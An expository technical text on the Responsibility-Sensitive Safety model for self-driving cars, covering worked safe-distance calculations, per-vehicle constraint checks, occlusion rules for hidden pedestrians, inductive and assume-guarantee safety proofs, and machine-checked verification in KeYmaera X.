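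For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway is 80 m from a stationary lorry, and the next lane is empty. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 112.5 m to stop. Changing lanes means moving about 3.5 m sideways. If the car can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² for half of that distance and slow down at the same rate for the other half, the lane change takes about 1.9 seconds and 56 m of road. The car can therefore avoid the lorry by changing lanes, but the state is still unsafe by definition because the emergency manoeuvre, braking, would not prevent a collision. A car that follows the RSS rules should never have come so close, since its safe distance from a stationary vehicle at this speed is about 135 m with the half-second response time of the earlier example.

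The drawback is therefore mostly extra distance and some lost speed. RSS also does not forbid swerving. The last of the five common-sense rules in the 2018 version requires a driver to avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another. This duty is in addition to the braking proof.

This approach could be more restrictive in dense traffic. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found that inevitable collision states are so common among crowds of people or robots that a robot avoiding all of them would have to stop and wait too often. A robot with only one permitted escape would reject even more states. Their method instead estimates the probability of a collision in each state and accepts some risk, so it no longer guarantees safety. RSS can keep its guarantee on a busy motorway only because the guarantee excludes collisions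 that other drivers cause.

### The star-shape calculation

In 2018, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replaced the single emergency manoeuvre with the proper response, which allows the ego vehicle a range of accelerations. Its path is therefore no longer fixed in advance, and a third car can influence how hard it brakes. Checking each pair of cars separately still works, because the two-car proof holds for every acceleration within the range. For example, a car merging from the right might make the ego vehicle brake at 6 m/s² rather than 4. The car behind has already allowed for braking of up to 8 m/s², and keeping a safe distance from the car in front never required gentler braking.

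The paper calls its method a "star-shape" calculation. The ego vehicle, at the centre of the star, works out its proper response to each other road user separately and ignores how they affect each other. Each response limits the ego vehicle's acceleration, and staying within the lowest upper limit satisfies all the other upper limits.

Take the sample values again, with braking of at least 4 m/s² from a rear car and at most 8 m/s² from a front car. Suppose the ego vehicle is too close to the car ahead, its response time has run out, and the car behind is too close to it. The three relevant calculations are:

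| Road user | Limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration (m/s²) | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | At most −4 | (−∞, −4] |
| Car behind | At least −8 | [−8, ∞) |
| Both together | Between −8 and −4 | [−8, −4] |

If a second car merged into a short gap ahead 0.2 seconds ago, the ego vehicle is still within its response time for that car, and the upper limit for it is +2. The existing limit of −4 is lower, so the permitted range stays the same. However many cars are too close in front or behind, no upper limit is below −4 and no lower limit is above −8, so the range can't become empty.

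*Joint feasibility* means that at least one action satisfies all the per-vehicle constraints together. In RSS it follows from the choice of duties. The RSS paper illustrates this by adding a duty for a front car to speed up a little when another car approaches quickly from behind. Suppose this duty required an acceleration of at least 1 m/s², while the constraint from the car ahead still required at most −4 m/s². The ego vehicle could not obey both rules, though each is reasonable alone. With both in force, the computer would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation, and safety would require a different kind of proof.

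Whether a car can follow the rules also depends on the braking limits chosen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that regulators could require stronger braking from robotic cars, which brake more effectively than typical human drivers. If a regulator raised the minimum braking to 9 m/s² but left the maximum for a front car at 8 m/s², a robotic car in the middle of a line could not comply, because it would have to brake at 9 m/s² or more and also at 8 m/s² or less. The previous section showed that the safe-distance formula can fail unless the rear car's minimum braking is below the front car's maximum. The same condition is necessary for joint feasibility.

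Joint feasibility also matters for the "utopia" claim that no accidents happen if everybody follows the rules. Suppose ten cars are driving in a line, with gaps that are only just safe, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². Each of the others has half a second to react and must then brake at between 4 and 8 m/s², which meets its obligations to its neighbours. All ten drivers can obey at the same time, and the two-car proof applies to each of the nine adjacent pairs. If the rules could contradict each other, the claim would still be technically true, but nobody could bring about the situation it describes.

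Sideways movement creates another chance for conflict. A rule telling drivers to steer away from any car that is too close would fail for a driver with a car on each side. RSS instead tells each driver to stop moving sideways relative to their own lane, whichever side the danger is on. Once the car is driving straight, it may move sideways only to get away from a neighbour that is too close. If neighbours on both sides are too close, it can only drive straight on, but one choice is enough. The RSS paper stresses that the response must refer to the car's own route rather than to the other vehicle, since otherwise two nearby vehicles could require opposite responses.

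Braking along the road and stopping sideways movement are separate duties in RSS, so responding to a danger ahead doesn't interfere with responding to one at the side. If each limit on acceleration in one direction is a range, and every two ranges overlap, then some acceleration satisfies all the limits. The same holds when the limits are rectangles with sides along and across the road, because the argument applies to each direction separately.

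It does not hold for limits that mix the two directions. Suppose the rules required braking of at least 6 m/s² and a sideways acceleration of at least 6 m/s², while the tyres could provide no more than 8 m/s² in total. The car could satisfy any two of these limits but not all three, because the two required accelerations together amount to about 8.5 m/s². If the rules required only 4 m/s² along the road and 1 m/s² across it, the total would be about 4.1 m/s², well within what dry tyres can provide. On ice, even the required braking can be impossible.

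### How much computation this saves

Suppose there are ten other vehicles, each with 100 possible actions per step, and the computer looks five steps ahead. Each vehicle has 100⁵ = 10¹⁰ possible sequences of actions. If the computer considers all ten vehicles together, it has to combine every sequence of one vehicle with every sequence of the others, which gives (10¹⁰)¹⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ joint futures. If it considers the vehicles one at a time, it has to check only 10 × 10¹⁰ = 10¹¹ sequences.

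Even with that enormous saving, a computer that checked a billion sequences per second would take 100 seconds to make a decision that must be made within a tenth of a second. Five steps also cover only half a second of driving. In the worst case from the previous section, the ego vehicle takes 5.75 seconds to stop, or about 58 steps, and a single other vehicle has 10¹¹⁶ possible sequences over that time.

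The safe-distance formula saves the computer from searching through the 10¹¹ sequences, because it already covers the worst of the front car's sequences. The computer evaluates the formula once for each of the ten vehicles, regardless of the number of steps. The separation into pairs is still necessary, because without it the computer would have to find the worst case among ten vehicles that could move in any combination.

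### When one car pushes another

The separate checks work only if each vehicle stays within its limits whatever the others do. Drivers can still react to each other, for example by braking when another swerves, as long as they stay within those limits. But a collision can push a car past its limits, moving it in ways that its own brakes, engine and steering could never produce.

Suppose the ego vehicle is following a car at the safe distance of 40.375 m, both at 20 m/s, when an oncoming lorry crosses the centre line and stops the front car almost instantly. The safe distance assumes that the front car travels at least 25 m while braking. Without those 25 m, the ego vehicle has only 40.375 m in which to stop, and in the worst case it needs 65.375 m. If it uses its whole response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², it will hit the front car at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h.

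Separate checks would not have predicted this crash, because the danger came from the front car and the lorry together. The front car could not have stopped so quickly by itself, and the lorry, which never came near the ego vehicle, might have passed its own check. The argument for separate checks fails here because it assumed that a vehicle's own behaviour was enough to explain how it got in the way.

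The ego vehicle could allow for the possibility by assuming that any car in front might stop instantly, which would raise the safe distance in this example to 65.375 m, a gap of more than three seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this as extreme, because treating every car ahead as stationary would prevent a normal flow of traffic. It would also be an incomplete solution, since a collision can push a car backwards or sideways into the next lane.

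The same premise can make the checks too cautious. A car two lanes away might be able to reach the ego vehicle's path only by driving through the car in between. A check that ignores the middle car may count that movement as possible. This error is safe because it only makes the ego vehicle give up a harmless action.

### Constraints that can conflict

Not every set of safety rules has joint feasibility built in. Control engineers often write safety conditions as *control barrier functions*, which work for drones, robot arms and cars alike. Such a function, usually written h, assigns a number to each state. The number is zero or more in the states that the engineer wants to stay in and negative in the rest. The controller must choose an action that satisfies

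dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The smaller h becomes, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If h starts at h(0), it is never below h(0)e⁻ᵅᵗ, so it never becomes negative. This is an invariant for continuous time.

To show that h is a control barrier function, the engineer has to show that in every state where h is zero or more, some available action satisfies the inequality. This corresponds to showing that every safe state has a cautious command. But when there is one such function for each neighbouring vehicle, each function can pass this test even if no single action satisfies all the inequalities.

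The two-car formula can serve as an example, though the calculation is an illustration and not a published result. Let h be the margin in front, the gap minus the safe distance. Both cars travel at 20 m/s, the front car is braking at 8 m/s², and α is 1 per second. One extra m/s² of acceleration by the ego vehicle makes the margin fall faster by 5.75 m/s, since its safe distance grows with its speed. The inequality then limits the ego vehicle's acceleration to (h − 20)/5.75:

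| Margin in front (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1.74 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.74 |
| 0 | −3.48 |

The ego vehicle therefore starts braking gently while it still has plenty of room. The 2018 RSS rule would not restrict its driving until the margin reached zero.

The same inequality applies to a car behind that is also travelling at 20 m/s, with a gap 2 m longer than its safe distance. Braking shortens the ego vehicle's stopping distance, so the rear car needs a longer gap. If the rear car holds its speed, the ego vehicle's acceleration must be at least −0.8 m/s². With no margin in front, the inequality for the car ahead requires at most −3.48 m/s². No acceleration satisfies both, even though neither gap is below its safe distance.

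The conflict disappears if the calculation assumes that the rear driver will brake at 4 m/s². The lower limit then drops from −0.8 to −10 m/s², and the ego vehicle may choose any acceleration from −10 to −3.48 m/s² that its brakes allow. The conflict therefore came from making the ego vehicle responsible for both gaps. RSS avoids this by making the rear driver responsible for keeping a safe distance, so the ego vehicle's only duty to that driver is to limit how hard it brakes.

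Where engineers can't assign duties in this way, they can let the controller break a constraint. The controller normally looks for the action closest to the planner's choice that satisfies every inequality. If there is none, an added term lets it violate an inequality but penalises larger violations more heavily. With a high enough penalty on the front margin and a low one on the rear, the controller in the example would brake at 3.48 m/s² and miss the rear limit by 2.68. It always produces an answer, and this one seems sensible. But the safety proof no longer covers the violated inequality, and engineers who set the penalties are also choosing which collision to risk.

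The engineer could also keep the car out of states in which the constraints conflict. At these speeds, the two inequalities have a common solution if the front margin plus 2.3 times the rear margin is at least 20 m. With a rear margin of 2 m, the ego vehicle would need a front margin of 15.4 m, or a total gap of about 56 m in front. Driving instructors similarly advise leaving more room ahead when somebody follows closely. The engineer would still have to prove that the car can maintain this stricter condition. That proof requires an assumption about the driver behind, because a driver who keeps closing in will use up the rear margin no matter what the ego vehicle does in front.

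Engineers can also define the safe states with a backup manoeuvre, as the 2017 RSS paper does. They choose one manoeuvre in advance and count a state as safe only if that manoeuvre satisfies every constraint from start to finish. The constraints then can't conflict in a safe state, because the next step of the manoeuvre satisfies all of them. As with the lorry on the motorway, the method rejects states from which only a different manoeuvre would work.

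## Lane changes, junctions and hidden road users

A car that follows another in one lane can only hit it from behind. Lane changes, junctions and parked cars create other ways to collide, and the 2018 RSS paper extends the induction to cover them. Each extension needs a moment when the gap was safe and a response that is certain to work if the driver begins it then.

### Danger from the side

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the safe distance between two cars side by side much as they do for one car behind another. In the worst case, both cars accelerate toward each other for the whole response time and then brake sideways at a guaranteed minimum rate until neither is moving sideways. The distance is safe if this leaves at least a small margin, μ, between them.

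Write a_s for the greatest sideways acceleration and b_s for the least sideways braking. A car that is moving toward its neighbour at sideways speed v then uses up

vρ + a_s ρ²/2 + (v + a_s ρ)²/(2b_s)

of the space between them, and the safe distance is the sum of this amount for both cars, plus μ. As an illustration, let ρ be 0.5 s, a_s and b_s both 1 m/s², and μ 10 cm. A car that is driving straight may use 25 cm, so two such cars need 60 cm between them. Cars 1.8 m wide in the middle of 3.5 m lanes have 1.7 m. If one of them drifts toward the other at 1 m/s, it may use 1.75 m by itself and the safe distance rises to 2.1 m, more than the lanes provide.

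The margin μ is there because no driver holds a perfectly straight line. RSS counts a car's sideways speed as zero if the car returns to its line before it has strayed by μ/2, so two cars that wander toward each other use up at most μ. (This definition depends on where the car goes next. A planner can apply it to its own intended path, but it can judge another car's wobble only afterwards.)

A situation is dangerous only if the distances along and across the road are both unsafe, since cars must be close in both directions to collide. Without this rule, every car in the next lane would have to stay 40 metres ahead or behind. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last:

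- If one car is following another, the sideways distance has been unsafe all along. When the gap along the road becomes too short, the rear car must brake.
- If two cars are side by side, the distance along the road has been unsafe all along. When one drifts too close, both must stop moving sideways toward each other.

Keeping a safe distance guarantees a good outcome only if drivers respond as soon as the gap becomes too small. Two cars side by side at 20 m/s have no gap along the road, and braking may not create one in time. If they drift too close, however, their sideways gap has only just become too small, so stopping the sideways movement is certain to prevent a collision.

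When two cars approach each other in the same lane, both must brake to a stop, and the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. RSS lets the car in its correct lane brake more gently than the one on the wrong side. With the earlier sample values, if both travel at 20 m/s and the car in its correct lane brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4, they need about 149 m between them.

### No collisions if everyone complies

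Lemma 5 of the 2018 paper covers a road with several lanes that all follow the same curve. Under the lemma, if all cars always make the proper response, no two of them ever collide. The proof takes an arbitrary pair of cars and, as in the single-lane proof, builds a list of times when the pair is not in danger.

When cars can move both along the road and sideways, a proper response can succeed without ending the dangerous situation. The cars may stop approaching each other in one of those directions and then stay close for miles. For example, two cars driving in parallel 50 cm apart are in a dangerous situation by the sample values above, even though neither is moving toward the other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore define the next time on the list as the moment when the cars separate, and the cars don't collide even if that moment never comes.

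Like the single-lane list, this one might never get past some finite time, and the same backward argument completes the proof. If the cars had collided, there would have been a last moment before the collision when one of the two distances was still safe. From then on, both cars made the response for that direction, which would have kept them apart.

### A driver who cuts in

Lemma 5 does not rule out a collision if even one driver ignores the rules. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, and a car in the next lane, at the same speed and 15 m ahead, moves into the ego vehicle's lane and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance is 40.375 m, so the two cars are now outside the set of states from which Lemma 5 rules out a collision, even though the ego vehicle did nothing to cause this.

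The gap along the road was too short before the other car moved over, so the sideways distance was the last to become unsafe. The basic proper response is therefore to stop moving sideways. The ego vehicle, which is driving straight, has already done this, and nothing in the basic rules requires it to brake. Its choice makes a large difference:

| Ego vehicle's reaction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Holds its speed | Hits the other car after 1.9 s, 15.5 m/s faster than it |
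| Brakes at 4 m/s² after half a second | Hits the other car after 2.3 s, 11.3 m/s faster than it |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second | Stops 5 m behind the other car |

"No collisions if everyone complies" does not apply here, because the other driver did not comply. "The ego vehicle is not responsible if it complies" still holds, but under the basic rules alone it holds for all three rows, including the one where the ego vehicle drives into the other car without braking. The state after the cut-in also counts as safe under the 2017 definition, which excludes only collisions for which the ego vehicle is responsible.

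The 2018 paper deals with this by turning its rule about avoidable accidents into a precise duty of evasive action. If another driver has not made the proper response and the ego vehicle has a legal evasive manoeuvre available, it must take it. To look for one, the planner predicts that the other car will keep its present acceleration until it stops, or its present speed if it isn't accelerating. The manoeuvre must avoid a collision with the other car on its predicted path and must end with the danger over. It is legal if it stays within the usual limits on acceleration and respects the ego vehicle's duties to everyone else, so the ego vehicle may not swerve into a neighbour or, with the sample values, brake harder than 8 m/s².

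The duty requires the ego vehicle to take the option in the last row of the table. If it chose either of the others, it would now be responsible too. In a milder case, where the other car cuts in and continues at 20 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² restores the safe distance in about 1.1 seconds. Mobileye's companion document, *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, applies the rules to 37 types of crash catalogued by the US road-safety regulator. It describes this response as a "minimal evasive effort" that should require only moderate braking.

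Evasive action isn't guaranteed to prevent a collision. If the other car cuts in 5 m ahead and brakes at 8 m/s², an ego vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard still hits it after 1.5 seconds, at a relative speed of 4 m/s. The prediction can also be wrong, because it assumes the other driver will carry on as before, whereas the safe distance allows for the worst that a driver may do. The duty to take evasive action can't invalidate Lemma 5, since every legal manoeuvre also satisfies the basic rules.

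The 2017 paper used a cruder rule to assign blame for an unsafe cut-in. Both drivers were responsible unless one was clearly closer to the centre of the lane and moving sideways no faster than the other. Two drivers who moved into an empty middle lane from opposite sides at the same speed would share the blame.

### Routes that meet

Lemma 5 requires "along the road" and "across the road" to each have a single meaning. Their meanings are the same for every lane of a motorway, but differ where roads merge or cross. The 2018 paper gives the example of a blue car close to a yellow car on one route and a red car on another. The blue car must drive straight along the yellow car's route if directions are measured against that route, but stay in the centre of the red car's route if they are measured against that one. It cannot do both because the routes point in different directions.

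RSS resolves the conflict by expressing every duty as braking along or across the driver's own route. The blue car then responds to the red car by braking along the road, and to the yellow car by stopping its sideways movement. It can do both at once, so a planner can still check other vehicles one at a time.

Safe distance also needs a new definition. A car that approaches from a side road has a very high sideways speed from the main road's point of view, and the old rule would make the main-road driver slow down for every car waiting at a stop sign. On crossing routes the sideways distance is practically always unsafe, as Mobileye notes, so the distance along the road has to do all the work. It can be safe for any of three reasons, and the reason determines who must brake when it no longer holds:

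| Why the distance is safe | Who must brake when it stops being safe |
|---|---|
| The car without priority can stop before it enters the other route | The car without priority |
| One car is nearer the crossing, and the other can stop behind it | The car behind, even if it has priority |
| The cars would reach every shared point at different times | Both |

With the earlier sample values, a side-road car at 10 m/s needs about 20.4 m to stop, and a main-road car at 20 m/s needs about 65.4 m. The main-road driver can ignore the side-road car while it is farther than its stopping distance from the main road. If the side-road car fails to stop and pulls out when the main-road car is still 70 m away, the main-road car has room to stop and must brake, despite having priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues express this as "right of way is given, not taken". They treat traffic lights the same way.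 A green light gives a route priority, but a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.

If the main-road driver had room to stop and didn't, that driver may be solely responsible under RSS, even though most people would also blame the driver who ignored the stop sign. Mobileye concedes this but defends the rule as a cautious one for an autonomous vehicle to follow, because the ego vehicle should never be blameless under RSS for a crash when a human judge would blame it.

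When the ego vehicle cannot tell which way another car will turn, it must satisfy the rules for every route that car might take. These checks cannot contradict each other, because each requires only braking along or across the ego vehicle's own route.

The 2018 paper says only that it is "easy to verify" that the inductive proof still holds in all these cases. The rows about stopping before a route or behind another car closely resemble the single-lane proof. The row about different arrival times is harder, because a car that brakes to a halt on a shared point stays there. The proof has to count the whole time a car blocks the point, which depends partly on the car's length, but the definition mentions only when the car can arrive. Details like these are one reason to have a computer check the proof.

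### Places without lanes

In a car park there may be no routes, so RSS uses all the paths each vehicle might follow if it brakes and all those it might follow if it drives on normally. The distance between two vehicles is safe if they cannot collide when both brake. It is also safe if they cannot collide when one particular vehicle brakes and the other drives on normally. For example, when one car follows another across the car park, only the car behind has to brake.

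Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limit the possible paths by using the fact that a car with its steering wheel held still moves roughly in a circle. The radius is the car's speed divided by the rate at which its heading changes, so a car moving at 3 m/s and turning at 0.3 radians per second follows a circle of radius 10 m. During the response time, the driver may change the radius and heading by limited amounts. After that, the car must stay on its circle and brake.

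The induction depends on two features of the structured case that still hold here. Each vehicle's possible positions in an emergency have known bounds, and a braking vehicle's duty does not depend on which neighbour is too close.

### Pedestrians in plain view

RSS applies the same rules to pedestrians, but with different numbers, and the rules also depend on which routes pedestrians may take and who has priority. A person standing on a residential street might set off in any direction, so RSS gives them a route along every line from where they stand. Suppose the person has a delay of half a second and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², compared with an estimated acceleration of 3.09 m/s² for Usain Bolt. During the delay, they move 25 cm and reach 1 m/s, and they need another 25 cm to stop. The ego vehicle must therefore be able to stay outside a circle of radius 50 cm around them.

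Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues overstate a running pedestrian's stopping distance by a factor of about three. For someone running at 10 km/h, with the same delay and accelerations, they give a distance of roughly 15 m, and the companion document repeats the figure. But the runner covers about 1.6 m during the delay, reaches about 3.8 m/s, and stops in a further 3.6 m, for a total of about 5 m. The runner would need 15 m only if they slowed down at about 0.5 m/s².

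A car must not enter the runner's path within the runner's stopping distance, whatever that distance is. If the car enters from farther away and the runner fails to stop, the runner is responsible.

At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car has priority and may drive at normal speed. At 50 km/h it needs about 35 m to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 40 m ahead, the driver must brake and would be responsible for a collision. At 30 m, the driver must still try to avoid the pedestrian but is not responsible if a collision is unavoidable.

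### Pedestrians and cars out of sight

A driver cannot respond to somebody who is hidden, and assuming the worst case is workable only with limits on what that person might be doing. When a car leaves a car park past the corner of a building, another car could always be out of view and travelling too fast to stop, so a driver who assumed the worst could never pull out.

Both versions of RSS solve this by letting the driver assume a maximum speed for hidden traffic. On a street with a limit of 30 km/h, a hidden car needs about 15.3 m to stop, so the driver can creep forward until at least that much road is visible. If the hidden car is doing 60 km/h, it needs almost 48 m, and its driver is responsible for the crash. The 2018 version calls this an unreasonable situation. It limits speed along and across the road, and forbids drivers to exceed these limits where other road users may not see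 them. The limits may depend on the place and on who has priority.

The two versions differ much more on hidden pedestrians. Under the 2017 paper's rule, the car is to blame for a collision unless the pedestrian ran into the side of a car that was hardly moving sideways, the pedestrian was moving faster than a set limit, or the car was at a complete stop. A driver passing a row of parked cars therefore has to be ready for a child to run out. Under the 2018 paper's rule, the driver may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not step into the road.

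Mobileye's companion document explains why the stricter rule seemed impractical. A child behind a parked car may not be visible to the front camera until the car is 0.3 m from the child's path. With the two-car sample values, a car moving at 1 m/s needs 1.25 m to stop. Even a car that doesn't accelerate during the response time would have to drive at about 0.5 m/s. According to the document, this would apply even to a car passing 5 m from the parked cars, because the child needs 15 m to stop and so might run into its path.

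With the corrected distance of about 5 m, that last claim barely holds, because a car 5 m away is at the edge of the child's stopping distance and slightly more room would remove the restriction. The argument still works for a narrow street, where a car may pass within a metre of the parked cars.

The companion document adds its own rule, under which a driver who hits a previously hidden pedestrian is not responsible if two conditions hold. The car must not have accelerated after the pedestrian became visible, and it must have braked until it stopped or hit them. Its average speed over that time must also have been lower than the pedestrian's. The three rules can disagree about the same crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s when a child appears 6 m ahead, running at 10 km/h. The driver takes half a second to react, then brakes at 4 m/s², and has no room to swerve. The car hits the child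 after 0.77 seconds, still moving at 6.9 m/s (25 km/h).

| Rule | Is the car responsible? |
|---|---|
| 2017 paper | Yes. The front of a moving car hit a child running at an ordinary speed. |
| 2018 paper | No. The car could assume that nobody would run out, and it responded once the child was visible. |
| Companion document | Yes. The car averaged 7.8 m/s and the child 2.8 m/s. |

The induction is valid under any of these rules, since it only shows that a car that follows the rules is never responsible. How much the theorem protects the child depends on what the rules define as the car's responsibility. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) makes a similar criticism, describing the main aim of RSS as ruling out responsibility, which is different from showing that no unreasonable risk remains.

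A planner can allow for hidden pedestrians without slowing to a crawl. The planner in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) assumes that someone may walk out from between two parked cars at up to 0.84 m/s. In a simulation where a pedestrian did so, the car stopped briefly and let them cross. A version without this precaution swerved around the pedestrian and missed them by only 0.3 m. However, the planner avoids crawling by assuming that pedestrians move slowly, and a child running at 10 km/h moves more than three times as fast as it allows for.

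### When another vehicle blocks the view

On a motorway, the car in front can hide a stationary one. If it swerves at the last moment, the ego vehicle may have no time to stop. To rule this out, the ego vehicle would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject here too. They put the necessary gap at 45 m for a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s². (With the calibration study's braking values and a half-second response time, their own formula requires about 79 m between two moving cars at that speed, so the judgement depends heavily on the numbers.)

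RSS lets the ego vehicle assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. More generally, a driver does not have to prepare for a hidden situation that could arise only if someone had already broken the rules.

When that assumption fails, a crash can happen in which neither vehicle in the collision is responsible. The ego vehicle hits the stationary car after making a permitted assumption, and the driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision. The 2017 claim that universal compliance would end all accidents relied on the premise that at least one of the parties who collide is always responsible. Hidden vehicles make that premise false, so the 2018 paper needs another proof.

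Lemma 6 provides one by showing that if everybody follows the rules for hidden road users, everybody behaves as though they could see each other. Lemma 5 then rules out collisions. The proof is an induction over the distance between two road users:

1. Two road users 10 cm apart can certainly see each other, so they respond properly.
2. Assume that every pair closer together than some distance d responds properly, and suppose that two cars exactly d apart do not. They must be hidden from each other by a third road user between them.
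3. The third road user is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so by assumption it responds properly to both.
4. Neither car may therefore dismiss the other as something that only rule-breaking could have put there. The rules require them to respond to each other after all, which contradicts the supposition.

Distance varies continuously, so this is an induction over the real numbers. The paper also gives a simpler version, an ordinary induction in steps of 1 cm. This works because every road user is at least 1 cm long, so each step to a closer pair reduces the distance by at least 1 cm.

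The proof's weak point is step 2, which assumes that whatever blocks the view is another road user. Buildings, fences and hedges can also hide two cars from each other, and they have no proper response for step 3 to use. As written, the proof therefore does not cover the paper's first example of a blocked view, a junction beside a building.

The gap looks repairable by induction over time instead of distance, using an argument that is not in the paper. If time is divided into steps and somebody eventually fails to respond properly to a hidden car, there must be a first step at which this happens. Everybody has behaved properly until then, so rule-breaking did not cause the situation. Nobody is exceeding the speed limits for hidden traffic, because the rules forbid it. The driver must therefore allow for the hidden car, and ignoring it breaks the rules for hidden road users at that step. If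 everybody follows those rules, no such first failure can occur. The argument holds whether a lorry or a wall blocks the view.

### Why relying on each other is not circular

In both arguments, drivers rely on each other to follow the rules. This looks circular, and Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), who study such proofs for computer programs, note that assumptions and guarantees that depend on each other are a known source of invalid reasoning.

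Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, show the difference with two small programs. Each program holds one number, initially 0, and repeatedly replaces it with a copy of the other's. Each guarantees that its number will always be 0 as long as the other's is, and when they run together, both numbers remain 0. Each also guarantees that its number will eventually be 1 if the other's eventually is, but neither number ever becomes 1.

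The promise about staying at 0 works because it can be broken only at a definite moment. The first program to change its number would do so while the other's was still 0, breaking the promise. A promise to reach 1 eventually is never broken at a definite moment, because the program could always keep it later. Computer scientists call a property that can fail only at a definite moment, such as "no collision", a *safety property*.

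The method of proving things about a system from promises of this kind is *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, developed an early form of it for programs that exchange messages. Jonsson and Tsay, in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, summarise the central idea: a component must keep its guarantee up to the present state if its surroundings have satisfied its assumption up to the state before. The guarantee must also hold at the start, before the component has anything to rely on. An induction then carries it forward:

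- At step 0, every component keeps its guarantee unconditionally.
- If every component has kept its guarantee up to step n, then every component's assumption has held up to step n, so each must keep its guarantee at step n + 1.

The one-step delay is essential because a plain promise of the form "if you follow the rules, so will I" has a loophole, as Abadi and Lamport point out. A component could break its guarantee first and be excused because its surroundings break the assumption later. In traffic, a driver who tailgates at noon could excuse himself because the driver in front ran a red light at 12:05. With the delay, he has no excuse, because nobody else had broken a rule when he began to tailgate. If two drivers are the first to break the rules, at the same instant, neither is excused.

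RSS duties suit this argument because what a driver must do depends on how the present danger arose, which is already in the past, and the response time gives the driver time to act.

Assume-guarantee reasoning also keeps proofs manageable. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) observe that invariants become complicated mainly because they must remain true after every step of an entire system. They use assume-guarantee reasoning to build invariants from the system's parts.

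The method does not show that traffic will keep moving. Suppose four cars reach a junction together and each waits for another to go first. All four obey the safety rules and will not collide, but they may wait forever. Proving that a car eventually gets through needs a different technique. Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982), in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, also separate safety from progress when verifying message-passing programs. They prove safety by induction on the number of messages sent, and progress with methods like those used to show that a program eventually finishes.

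## Proofs checked by computer

Some of the RSS proofs have gaps that are easy to miss, such as the buildings left out of the proof about hidden road users. A *proof assistant*, or theorem prover, is a program that catches gaps like these. The user states a theorem in a formal language and supplies a proof, which the program accepts only if every step follows from a small set of fixed rules.

Driving is difficult for a prover to handle because the car's computer makes decisions at separate instants, while positions and speeds change continuously in between. Engineers call a system that combines these two kinds of change a *hybrid system*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have built several provers for hybrid systems, including KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X, and have applied them to car following since 2011.

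The user describes the traffic as a short program that repeats a loop. Each round sets an acceleration for every car, and then the cars move. The program can leave a choice open, for example "any acceleration from −8 to 2 m/s²", and the theorem must then hold for every allowed choice. One proof therefore covers every controller that stays within the range.

### The loop rule applied to car following

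Strauss and Mitsch used KeYmaera X to prove the single-lane rules of RSS. In their program for two cars driving in the same direction, each round has three parts:

1. If the gap is at least the safe distance, the ego vehicle may choose any acceleration from −B to a. Otherwise it must brake at b or harder, or stay still if it has already stopped.
2. The front car may do as it likes, as long as it doesn't brake harder than B.
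3. Both cars keep their chosen accelerations for any length of time up to ρ, and neither may reverse.

The loop can run any number of times, so the prover needs induction. To show that a property P holds after every round, the user has to find an invariant J that meets three requirements:

| Requirement | In car following |
|---|---|
| J holds at the start | The gap at the start is at least the safe distance |
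| If J holds before a round, it holds after it | This must be true for every permitted acceleration and every duration up to ρ |
| J implies P | J must rule out a collision |

Strauss and Mitsch use an invariant with two parts. Write x_r and x_f for the positions of the ego vehicle and the front car. The first part is x_r ≤ x_f, so the ego vehicle has not run into the front car. The second is

x_r + v_r²/(2b) ≤ x_f + v_f²/(2B),

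which means that the ego vehicle, braking at only b, would stop no farther along the road than the front car braking at B. With both cars at 20 m/s and the earlier sample values, the second part requires a gap of 25 m. The safe distance is 40.375 m, so the first requirement is easy to meet. The third is immediate because J includes x_r ≤ x_f.

Most of the work is in the second requirement. If the round begins with a safe gap, the safe distance already allows for the worst that both cars can do within ρ. If the gap is too short, the ego vehicle brakes, and a short calculation shows why that is enough. Let s be the distance between the two stopping points, the right side of the inequality minus the left. While the cars move with accelerations a_r and a_f, s changes at the rate

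v_f(1 + a_f/B) − v_r(1 + a_r/b).

The front car brakes no harder than B, so the first bracket is never negative. The ego vehicle brakes at b or harder, so the second bracket is never positive. Therefore s cannot shrink, and the second part of J still holds after the round.

The first part of J, x_r ≤ x_f, is guaranteed to stay true only if b is no greater than B. When the bumpers touch, the two positions are equal and the second part of J reduces to v_r²/(2b) ≤ v_f²/(2B). If b is no greater than B, the ego vehicle cannot be the faster car at that moment, so it isn't running into the other one. In the earlier example of a crash from a 7 m gap, the ego vehicle had the stronger brakes, and the cars collided even though the second part of J was true at the start (56.25 ≤ 57). A person writing the proof by hand might overlook this condition, but a prover would reject the step without it. Strauss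 and Mitsch's theorem lists b < B among its assumptions.

A round may end at any moment up to ρ, so proving that J holds at the end of every possible round also proves that it holds at every moment during the round. This rules out a collision between two checks. The loop rule covers only finitely many rounds, a limitation it shares with the list of times in the 2018 proof. This doesn't matter for a real computer, because each round takes at least some fixed amount of time, so finitely many rounds are enough to reach any future moment.

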